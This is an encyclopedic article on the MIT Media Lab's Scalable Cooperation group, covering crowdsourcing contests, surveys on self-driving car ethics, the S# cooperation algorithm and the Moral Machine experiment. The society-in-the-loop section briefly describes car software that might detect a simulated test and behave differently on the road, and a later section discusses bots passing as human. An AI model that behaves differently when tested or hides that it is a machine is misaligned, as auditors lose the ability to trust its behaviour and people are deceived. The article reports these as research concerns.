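# The Moral Machine and machine behaviour: Iyad Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab

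## The group and its first studies of people and machines, 2015–2019

Scalable Cooperation was a research group at the MIT Media Lab, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory where engineers, designers and social scientists work together. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan led the group from 2015 until June 2020. It studied how large numbers of people cooperate, and what changes when some of the participants are machines. Its members ran behavioural experiments on people they recruited online, built websites for the public and wrote algorithms. Much of their early work on machines concerned self-driving cars, which their papers also call "autonomous vehicles". This work led to the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

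### From crowdsourcing contests to a research group

Rahwan is from Aleppo, Syria. He earned a doctorate at the University of Melbourne and taught in Dubai before moving to the Masdar Institute, a research university in Abu Dhabi with close ties to MIT. In 2010 he came to MIT and met Manuel Cebrian, a postdoctoral researcher whose team had just won a contest on crowdsourcing, which means giving a job to a large, open crowd. Rahwan tells the story in *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (Nautilus, 2014).

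The contest was the Network Challenge of 2009. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tethered ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States, and the first team to report all ten would win. Cebrian's team finished in 8 hours and 52 minutes. Rahwan joined the analysis afterwards, and Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) explained in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* how the team had paid its helpers. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder got $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder got $1,000, and the payment kept halving with each earlier recruiter. The sum 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + … never reaches 4,000, so the payments could not exceed the amount set aside. The finder's $2,000 did not depend on the length of the chain, so finders had no reason to hide who had recruited them.

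The scheme led people who would never see a balloon themselves to recruit others. Almost 4,400 people signed up in about 36 hours. Excluding those who joined alone, 56% of participants recruited nobody further, compared with 91% in an earlier study of online recommendations that offered a lottery ticket as the reward. A finder could have exploited the scheme to collect nearly the whole $4,000 by inventing a string of false identities and "recruiting" them one after another, but Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done so.

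Rahwan and Cebrian then entered contests together. In the US State Department's Tag Challenge of March 2012, five actors playing thieves walked around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington for 12 hours, and teams had to find and photograph them with only a mug shot of each. Their team won by finding three of the five, though none of its members lived in any of the cities. In *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) estimated that about 46% of the Twitter messages about the hunt reached someone in a target city, compared with about 5% if the messages had spread without direction, so people were evidently choosing whom to contact despite the time pressure.

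The Shredder Challenge of 2011 went worse. DARPA asked entrants to reconstruct five shredded documents, and Rahwan and Cebrian put the scraps on an online board open to anyone. After five days they stood third among 9,000 competitors. Then a member of a rival group began to scatter the pieces. On the fourth puzzle, 342 users had made 39,299 moves over more than 38 hours, and one attacker undid all their work with 416 moves in about an hour. The team finished sixth. The crowd fixed 86% of honest mistakes in under ten minutes but had no defence against deliberate attack. Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues found in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* that participation and efficiency stayed lower afterwards. Rahwan concluded in Nautilus that a crowdsourcing system needs rules and checks, much as a market or a political institution does.

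Rahwan brought roughly that programme to the Media Lab in 2015. The early group page, MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation*, lists the contests alongside newer projects on honest survey answers, peer pressure, the ethics of self-driving cars and cooperation between people and machines. Cebrian became a research scientist in the group. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built the Moral Machine site, and Morgan Frank worked on labour markets. Two psychologists from outside the group, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and Azim Shariff, then at the University of Oregon, shaped the work on cars as much as anyone in it. Both had published with Rahwan in 2014 on the limits of social learning in networks.

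Part of the group's funding came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta launched the fund in January 2017 with $27 million. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* cited Rahwan's group as an example of existing research on AI ethics. The first grants included $5.9 million for the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center together, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, which listed self-driving cars as one of three core areas. Hoffman had supported Rahwan's research on self-driving cars before the fund existed.

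### The social dilemma of self-driving cars

The moral question behind that research goes back at least to 1967, when the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto another where there is one. Philosophers call this case and its variants the trolley problem, and use it to separate two ideas that usually support the same choice: the utilitarian idea that the right act is the one that leaves the fewest dead, and the idea that killing someone is worse than letting others die.

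A human driver has no time to weigh such choices in a real emergency, but someone decides how software will behave long before the crash. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) argued in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in June 2016, that with millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very unlikely cases will occur. Programmers must write a rule for these cases whether or not they occur. Unlike Foot's tram example, the self-driving car case also involves a passenger who paid for the vehicle and who may die under the utilitarian rule.

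Between June and November 2015, the three researchers ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), a car could kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also rated how cars should work on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85, but only 67% expected cars to minimise casualties in practice.

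In the second survey (451 people), only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose as more lives were at stake. In the third survey (259 people), some participants imagined a family member beside them in the car, and they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale on average.

When asked about buying, however, the same 259 people gave a median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and then by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for likelihood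 of buying.

A hypothetical town shows why economists call this a social dilemma. Its 1,000 residents each own a car and also walk. Each car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of meeting the emergency from the first survey, in which either its one passenger or ten pedestrians will die. The table gives one owner's chance of being killed, in round figures per 1,000. Only the ten-to-one ratio comes from the survey.

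| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

The owner is safer by 1 in 1,000 in the self-protective car, whatever the neighbours do. Every owner faces the same choice, so even owners who are neither confused nor unusually selfish all buy that car, and everyone ends up with a risk of 10 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 1,000 they could have had.

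The textbook remedy is a law, as with compulsory vaccination before school. The last two surveys tested how people would respond to one. Participants in the fifth (376 people) accepted legal enforcement of the sacrifice more readily for algorithms than for human drivers, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint even when ten lives were at stake (the 95% confidence interval ran from 33 to 46 out of 100). In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if self-driving cars prevent most ordinary crashes, a rule that discourages buyers could cause more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevents in emergencies. They did not estimate either number. The argument is stronger if emergencies are rare, because a utilitarian rule would then save few lives while a delay would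 cause just as many deaths.

The purchase figures may not predict what people would actually buy. They are stated preferences about a hypothetical case, and participants gave them while picturing their own death or a relative's. A real buyer would face a tiny change in risk and have many other things to consider. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public issue and might not last, and critics later argued that the dilemma is an artefact of the cases chosen. The preference for saving the greater number seems more robust, since it also appears outside questionnaires. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in a virtual car heading for groups of human-like figures, and the participants mostly steered to spare the larger number.

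### Society-in-the-loop

If buyers will not choose the rule they think is right and voters will not accept having it imposed, someone has to negotiate a compromise. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, an essay first posted online in August 2016, Rahwan (2017) tried to describe what that would involve. He started from the engineering term "human-in-the-loop", which describes a system where a person supervises an automated process, as a pilot watches an autopilot. The person can catch the machine's errors and be held responsible when things go wrong. This works well when everyone affected wants the same thing, such as a safe landing.

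An algorithm that drives millions of cars has no such agreed goal. Passengers and pedestrians want different things from it, and no supervisor's expertise can settle whose risk should increase to reduce someone else's. For such systems, Rahwan proposed adding a social contract. This idea in political philosophy, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, holds that authority is legitimate when the governed consent to it in return for an order that lets strangers cooperate. Society would have to agree on how to trade values against each other, such as privacy against security, and on who benefits and who loses. It already does this with speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent road deaths but also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that the public will tolerate and revise it as they learn. With self-driving cars, the trade-off may be hidden in many small design choices, and it can shift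 as the software learns from experience.

Rahwan described tools for each part of the job. Surveys such as the Moral Machine can measure what people expect. For settling conflicts, he pointed to voting methods from computational social choice and to a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, based on the work of John Rawls. Leben proposed that cars choose as people would if they did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian, which means making the worst outcome as mild as possible. To check compliance, Rahwan wanted auditors to test what an algorithm does, because reading its source code reveals little about behaviour that emerges from code and data together. Citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, he warned that a car's software might detect a simulated test, perhaps from the unusually high number of ethical dilemmas in it, and behave differently on the road. Auditing therefore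 has to continue after the car is on sale.

The essay acknowledges that public opinion is a poor guide to technical policy and limits the public's role to shaping the values by which experts are judged. It offers less guidance on what to do when its own tools give different answers. Suppose a car must either bruise ten people or kill one. Rawls's rule would choose the bruises, but if all eleven people voted purely in their own interest, they would choose the death by ten votes to one. The term "society-in-the-loop" describes the bargaining that has to happen, but the essay leaves open who sets the terms.

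### Cooperating with machines

Besides studying how people bargain over self-driving cars, the group studied how machines themselves interact with people, its other main line of research. Rahwan's group worked with the computer scientist Jacob Crandall of Brigham Young University on *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether an algorithm could learn to cooperate with a person whose interests partly conflict with its own.

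The tests used repeated games, in which the same two players meet for many rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous of these games, each player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect. In this version, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting. Over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection, which makes steady cooperation possible, but they have to work out how to reach it.

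Crandall and colleagues first ran 25 existing algorithms against one another across two-player games in which each player had two choices. One of them, S++, was a top performer on every measure. But it did poorly when paired with a person, and the two cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People playing other people did not cooperate consistently either. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more when they can talk, even if what they say isn't binding and doesn't directly affect the payoffs ("cheap talk"), so the researchers gave S++ a way to send and use messages. They called the result S#, pronounced "S sharp".

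S# first computes a set of strategies, called "experts", from the game's payoffs. The version that played people had 13. Five each stick to one compromise, such as both players cooperating every round or taking turns getting the larger payoff. Five more offer the same compromises but punish a partner who deviates, until the partner has lost more than it gained by deviating. The other three include a cautious strategy that secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the partner does, and a simple learning strategy that adapts to the partner's play.

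The choice among experts turns on a number called the aspiration level, the average payoff per round that the algorithm currently treats as achievable. S# sets aside every expert whose potential payoff falls below that level. It also sets aside those that do not fit the partner's latest proposal, unless that would leave none. It picks one of the rest, follows it for *m* rounds and then updates the aspiration level α from the average payoff *R* in those rounds:

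α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m) R

Here λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, λ^m is 0.9, and a spell of mutual defection has just yielded 1 point a round. The new α is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If payoffs stay below α, it keeps falling, and experts that aim for lower payoffs can be chosen again. While payoffs meet α, nothing prompts S# to look for a better option, so it tends to keep cooperating once cooperation is established.

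The same mechanism produces the messages. S# chose from 19 fixed phrases, and human players had to use the same list (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017, a preprint also titled *Cooperating with Machines*). Each expert links phrases to events in the game. An expert that punishes opens with a proposal and a threat. It praises a partner who goes along and complains about one who does not, then announces the punishment and finally declares forgiveness. S# stops sending messages when a partner keeps ignoring its proposals, and it gives less weight to proposals from a partner who has broken earlier ones.

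Three studies with 220 participants and 472 games followed. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games through a screen that hid who or what their partner was. Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds in which both partners cooperated doubled for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as those pairs did with them, and more often with messages. Many volunteers could not tell S# from a person, although it sent more threats and hostile remarks and less praise than people did.

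The machines did better than people because many human players stopped cooperating after cooperation had started, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable number did not do what they had said they would. Crandall and colleagues estimated that without these two habits, two people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S#. The studies with people used five games, all with two players who could see the full payoffs, so they provide little evidence about larger groups or games with hidden information.

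Cooperation also depended on what people were told about their partner. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) examined how people play when they know, or think they know, whether their partner is a person or a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, this time without messages. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so that they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

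Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with people, because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds while the bots kept it steady. But labelling a partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to wipe out the advantage. This prejudice was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before, and fifty rounds of experience did not eliminate it. Another 190 participants read, before playing a bot that disclosed it was one, that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but the advice had no apparent effect on their behaviour.

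Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues took this to mean that society must decide how much efficiency it will give up so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They compared hidden bots to the blind auditions that orchestras use to guard against prejudice, but granted that the bots are harder to defend. The difficulty is consent, because a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people could agree only to a general policy in advance. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, in comments to Nature Middle East (2019), preferred a right to know in most situations, and at least whenever the exchange could cause material or psychological harm. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it measured points in a game and did not measure the harms that concerned Mittelstadt.

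### Public demonstrations and work on jobs

The group also made projects for the general public. The Nightmare Machine (2016) generated frightening faces and places, Shelley (2017) wrote horror stories in turns with Twitter users, Deep Empathy (2017) showed familiar cities as if a distant disaster had struck them, and Deep Angel (2018) erased objects from photographs. Norman (2018) made the clearest scientific point. Pinar Yanardag, Cebrian and Rahwan trained an image-captioning program on material from a gruesome section of Reddit, then showed inkblots to it and to a standard program. Fortune (2018) reported that the standard program saw a small bird in one blot, while Norman's caption was "man gets pulled into dough machine". In another, the standard program saw a person with an umbrella and Norman saw a man shot dead in front of his wife. MIT Media Lab's *Norman* page says that when people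 call an algorithm biased, the data is often to blame. The program was real, but its backstory was partly a prank, as Live Science's *Meet 'Norman,' the Darkest, Most Disturbed AI the World Has Ever Seen* pointed out. The page went up on 1 April and blamed something "fundamentally evil" in the program's architecture, which is the opposite of the lesson about data. Because an inkblot has no correct caption, Norman illustrates how far training data can change a system's output but doesn't measure how much of the bias in any working system comes from its data.

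Frank, Rahwan and others meanwhile studied automation and jobs. In a 2018 study, they found that small cities face a greater impact from automation than large ones.

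## The Moral Machine experiment, 2016–2020

The 2015 surveys on self-driving cars varied only a few details of the crash at a time, such as the number of pedestrians. They could not show whether people also care about a victim's age, gender or status, or whether people in different countries agree. A dozen such features combine into millions of possible crashes, far too many for an ordinary survey, so Rahwan's group built the Moral Machine as an online game and hoped it would spread. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018).

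### What visitors saw

The researchers say the site opened on 23 June 2016, although some press reports give 2014. Each dilemma showed two pictures of how an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car might end. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. They could also click a button to read a description of the characters and their fates.

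Each session had 13 dilemmas. At the end, visitors saw which character they had spared most often, which they had sacrificed most often, and how much each of nine considerations had mattered in their choices compared with the average visitor's. They could share this summary with friends. From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. By March 2017 the team had translated the site from English into nine other languages.

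Rahwan told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that at one point 300 decisions were arriving every second. In MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, he said the project aimed to give the public a simple way into the debate and to find out which factors people think a car should consider. When a PBS writer admitted in *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* to squirming at the game, Rahwan replied that this was the intended effect.

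### How the site generated its dilemmas

The site had 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each dilemma set two groups of one to five characters against each other.

Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session came from about 26 million possibilities, with two focused on each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In each of these twelve, the site also randomly set which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, making nine factors in all. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. The researchers included criminals, doctors and pregnant women, who belonged to none of the nine factors, mostly for variety.

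The random settings allow researchers to separate one motive from another. If elderly pedestrians always crossed against the signal, a visitor who spared the young might be favouring people who obey the law. Because the site assigned legality at random, elderly pedestrians crossed legally about as often as young ones, so the effect of legality cancels out when researchers compare ages over millions of dilemmas.

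### From clicks to a measure of preference

Conjoint analysis is the general name for surveys of this type, which vary many features at once and then estimate how much each one sways the choice. Awad and colleagues expressed each estimate as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is

AMCE = P(a young character is spared) − P(an elderly character is spared),

averaged over all the other features. Take 1,000 dilemmas between young and elderly characters. If visitors spare the young in 745 of them and the elderly in 255, the AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the figure in the *Nature* paper. A value of 0 would mean that age made no difference on average, and a value of 1 would mean that visitors always spared the young.

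Averaging can hide large differences between situations. Suppose the young pedestrians crossed legally in half of those 1,000 dilemmas and visitors spared them 420 times out of 500, an effect of 0.68. In the other half they were jaywalking and visitors spared them only 325 times out of 500, an effect of 0.30. The average is still 0.49, though age mattered more than twice as much when the young crossed legally. (These split figures are invented.) The AMCE also does not distinguish a public in which everyone leans towards the young from one in which three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old.

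Awad and colleagues found that the estimates changed little with the order of the dilemmas or with which picture stood on the left. The effects were larger among visitors who opened the written descriptions, so confusion about the drawings had probably not inflated them. The direction and ranking of the effects stayed the same when the researchers used only each visitor's first complete session, before the summary could influence anyone.

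### Worldwide preferences

| Feature | Side that visitors favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Number | More characters over fewer | Strong |
| Age | Young over elderly | Strong |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Weaker but clear |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Weaker but clear |
| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
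| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | Weak |

The researchers also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult, using dilemmas in which a character appeared alone. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared. The girl's chance was 0.15 higher than the adult's. Visitors strongly preferred humans to pets on average, but Awad told an audience at KSJ (2018), MIT's science journalism programme, that they were more likely to save a dog than a criminal, and least likely to save a cat.

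The team used the optional survey to examine whether these preferences varied with respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. In the 492,921 completed surveys they analysed, all six had little effect. Gender and religion had the largest effects. Men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious respondents were slightly more inclined than less religious ones to spare humans over pets. No group reversed a preference; men, for instance, also favoured sparing women.

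### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine AMCEs. They put the AMCEs on a common scale, so that each counted equally, and then ran a hierarchical clustering. This procedure starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the differences within groups, until all the countries are joined in one tree. Its main branches formed three clusters.

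The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The names are only loosely geographical, but the groups roughly match an existing map of cultural values. The same groups emerged when the researchers looked only at visitors who had never opened the written descriptions, so differences in translation are unlikely to explain them.

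Visitors from Eastern countries had a much weaker preference than others for sparing the young over the elderly, and people of high status over those of low status. Both preferences were strongest in the Southern cluster, where people also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit characters, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally.

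These are differences of degree, and people in the Eastern cluster also generally spared the young. The common scale can make a gap look more important than it is, because it measures each country's distance from the average relative to how much countries vary. When nearly all countries agree on a feature, a small difference in actual choices looks large.

### What goes with the differences, and what might cause them

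Several characteristics of a country helped predict its people's answers. Visitors from individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young. People in richer countries, and in those with a stronger rule of law, were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Where economic inequality was greater, people more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. The preference for sparing women was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's. People in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans.

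The rank correlations behind these findings ranged from 0.29 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Even at 0.5, one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so there were many exceptions.

The correlations do not show causation. Awad and colleagues suggested that living with inequality might teach people to value the rich more, or that weak egalitarian norms might lead people both to tolerate inequality and to favour executives over the homeless, and the data fit either explanation. Wealth, individualism and strong institutions also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The team's regressions controlled for several such factors and the relationships held, but regressions can adjust only for what has been measured. Neighbouring countries also share history, religion and language, so 100 countries provide less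 independent evidence than 100 unrelated cases would.

The researchers also treated the correlations as a sign that the data were sound, since random clicking would not reproduce a map of world cultures. This is a fair answer to the worry about careless players. It is less convincing on the question of who played, because the kind of people who find an originally English-language internet game about self-driving cars may vary with a country's wealth and culture.

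Most survey respondents were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, the team reweighted the answers to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. If women make up a quarter of a sample but half of the population, for example, this method counts each woman's answer twice. The direction and ranking of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. Reweighting cannot correct for respondents' interest in technology or moral puzzles. The huge sample doesn't correct for it either, because the small standard error, 0.0008 for the age effect, describes only random error.

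Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was self-selected and warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also admitted that the dilemmas were unrealistic. Each scenario specified with certainty who was a child or an executive and who would die. Real sensors provide only probabilities, and the experiment did not measure how people would weigh a likely injury to one person against a less likely death of another. Visitors also could not ask for equal treatment, which later became one of critics' main objections.

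### Germany's ethics code

The German government had already written rules for such cases. In 2016 its transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a commission of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry representatives and others, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission's 20 rules appear in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Awad and colleagues compared their results with two of these rules.

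Rule 7 requires a car to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which agrees with the public's strong preference for sparing humans over pets. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, which conflicts with public preferences. The conflict is greatest over age, but the milder preferences for sparing women and fit people also break the rule.

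Rule 9 is less clear about numbers. It forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission distinguished the two by when the choice is made. A car programmed in advance to keep casualties low reduces the risk to everyone, as long as nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several in an actual emergency. Its members could not agree about cases in which everyone involved is already in danger.

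Awad and colleagues concluded that rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice the few for the many, and that the public would strongly support such programming. The support in their data extends beyond what the commission was willing to allow. In many Moral Machine dilemmas, saving the larger group meant steering into a smaller one that would otherwise have been safe, which is close to the act the commission ruled out. The commission went further in rule 8, where it denied that programmers can settle true dilemmas between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

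The researchers argued that a government that gives children no special status must explain why and expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices a child. The experiment did not test that prediction, because it recorded what visitors would choose, not how they would react to a car that chose differently. The researchers did not ask Germany to follow the public, and at KSJ Awad said more bluntly of the users' decisions, "We don't believe [they] should be implemented."

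Germany put the ban into law in July 2021, when it passed an act on autonomous driving that requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, pointed out that the act does not define those characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker worse than someone crossing legally. They also wanted a clearer statement on whether cars may count potential victims. Lütge had served on the 2017 commission.

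### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The commission's distinction between lowering everyone's risk and sacrificing a particular person resembles one that philosophers have long studied with trolley problems. In June 2017 the Moral Machine site added a "Classic" mode with three such problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They included only visitors who had answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 such visitors.

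In each case a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man in blue acts:

- In Switch, he can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, but the boxcar will hit one person there and stop.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into its path, which will slow it enough to save the five.

The numbers of deaths are the same in all three cases. In Switch, the one death is a side effect, and the five would be saved even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, the victim's body saves the five, and the man has to use force directly against the victim. Loop lies between the two, because the man only flips a switch but the rescue works because the boxcar hits someone. Many people find it hard to say whether he intends that death or merely foresees it.

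The sample was young and mostly male. On average across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person to save five in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, where they would have to push someone. The order was the same in all 42 countries. So the wish to save more lives, one of the three strongest preferences in the car experiment, depends heavily on what the rescuer has to do.

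A separate project supports part of the universal pattern. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, Bago and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries they studied. Awad and colleagues proposed that the shared order comes from basic processes of thought rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objected that Awad and colleagues had offered no evidence for this explanation. The objection seems right, since a norm against using people's bodies as tools could also exist in every country.

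The share of people who accepted the sacrifice varied much more between countries. Chinese and Japanese participants accepted it far less often than Americans, as earlier studies had found. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese among the least willing in the East, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between the regions. Countries also differed in how much less they accepted the sacrifice in Footbridge than in Loop. If these differences were due to chance, they would have been smaller among countries with large samples, but they were not. The gap between Switch and Loop did vary less among countries with larger samples.

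To explain the varying levels, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier research had found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others. Seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friendships last for life and are hard to replace than where new friends are easy to find. People in societies with low relational mobility may therefore avoid expressing the view or even holding it.

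The data fit this prediction. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the association held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. Most of the association came from Asian countries. Among these countries alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the sample was so small that the confidence interval for Loop ran from 0.05 to 0.98.

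The proposed mechanism is less well supported than the correlation. The researchers noted that the evidence on trustworthiness came only from Western societies, where relational mobility is high, while their explanation depends on the effect existing where mobility is low. In a later *Reply to Claessens et al.*, Bonnefon and his co-authors also raised the possibility that only the Footbridge sacrifice makes a bad impression on others. If so, fear for one's reputation cannot explain why relational mobility predicts answers to Switch at least as well as it predicts answers to Footbridge.

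## Objections to the Moral Machine and the authors' replies, 2018–2026

### Would people rather have equal treatment?

The Moral Machine forced visitors to choose between two groups, with no option to treat both the same. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this format had produced some of the recorded preferences, above all those based on personal features such as gender, age and status. They tested the idea in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published in March 2020 with a reply from the Moral Machine team.

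Their main study had 2,352 participants from two roughly representative samples, one American and one British. Each person answered a separate question about each feature. About half could only choose which group the car should kill. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally.

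Equal treatment may have sounded attractive because that option did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law. A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve, and the other used personal features as well. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. Because the second car combined age, gender and status, people who wanted to protect children but not the rich had no option that matched their view.

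In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording, pointing out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" describes equal treatment just as accurately but sounds much worse. The more neutral wording of the second study had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so.

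The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with one slider for each of the nine factors and drag it towards, say, a baby or an elderly person. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most favoured the young, and the most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint. The slider and dilemma results clearly differed only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

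| Feature | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray's surveys | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Equal | Save the young |
| Law | Equal at first, save the lawful after rewording | Save the lawful |
| Status | Equal | Equal |
| Gender and fitness | Equal | Equal |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about age. On that question, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment.

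The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, calculated from the dilemmas the user had just answered. If a visitor had spared the young, the age slider was already set towards the young, so moving it slightly or leaving it alone would reproduce the forced choice. The team repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it and got the same pattern, but those people had also started from an estimate based on their answers. The status slider provides some reassurance, since users did move it back to the middle, but they had less far to move it because the preference for high status was much weaker than the preference for youth.

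In the first study, nearly everyone who had to choose between women and men saved the women, but when people could avoid choosing, nearly all of them did. Both answers can be sincere if people have a slight preference that they would use to break a tie but would not want written into a rule. In that case, the Moral Machine measures the preference but provides little evidence of whether people want cars to act on it. The public may want a rule based on age, but neither forcing a choice nor letting people avoid one shows this reliably.

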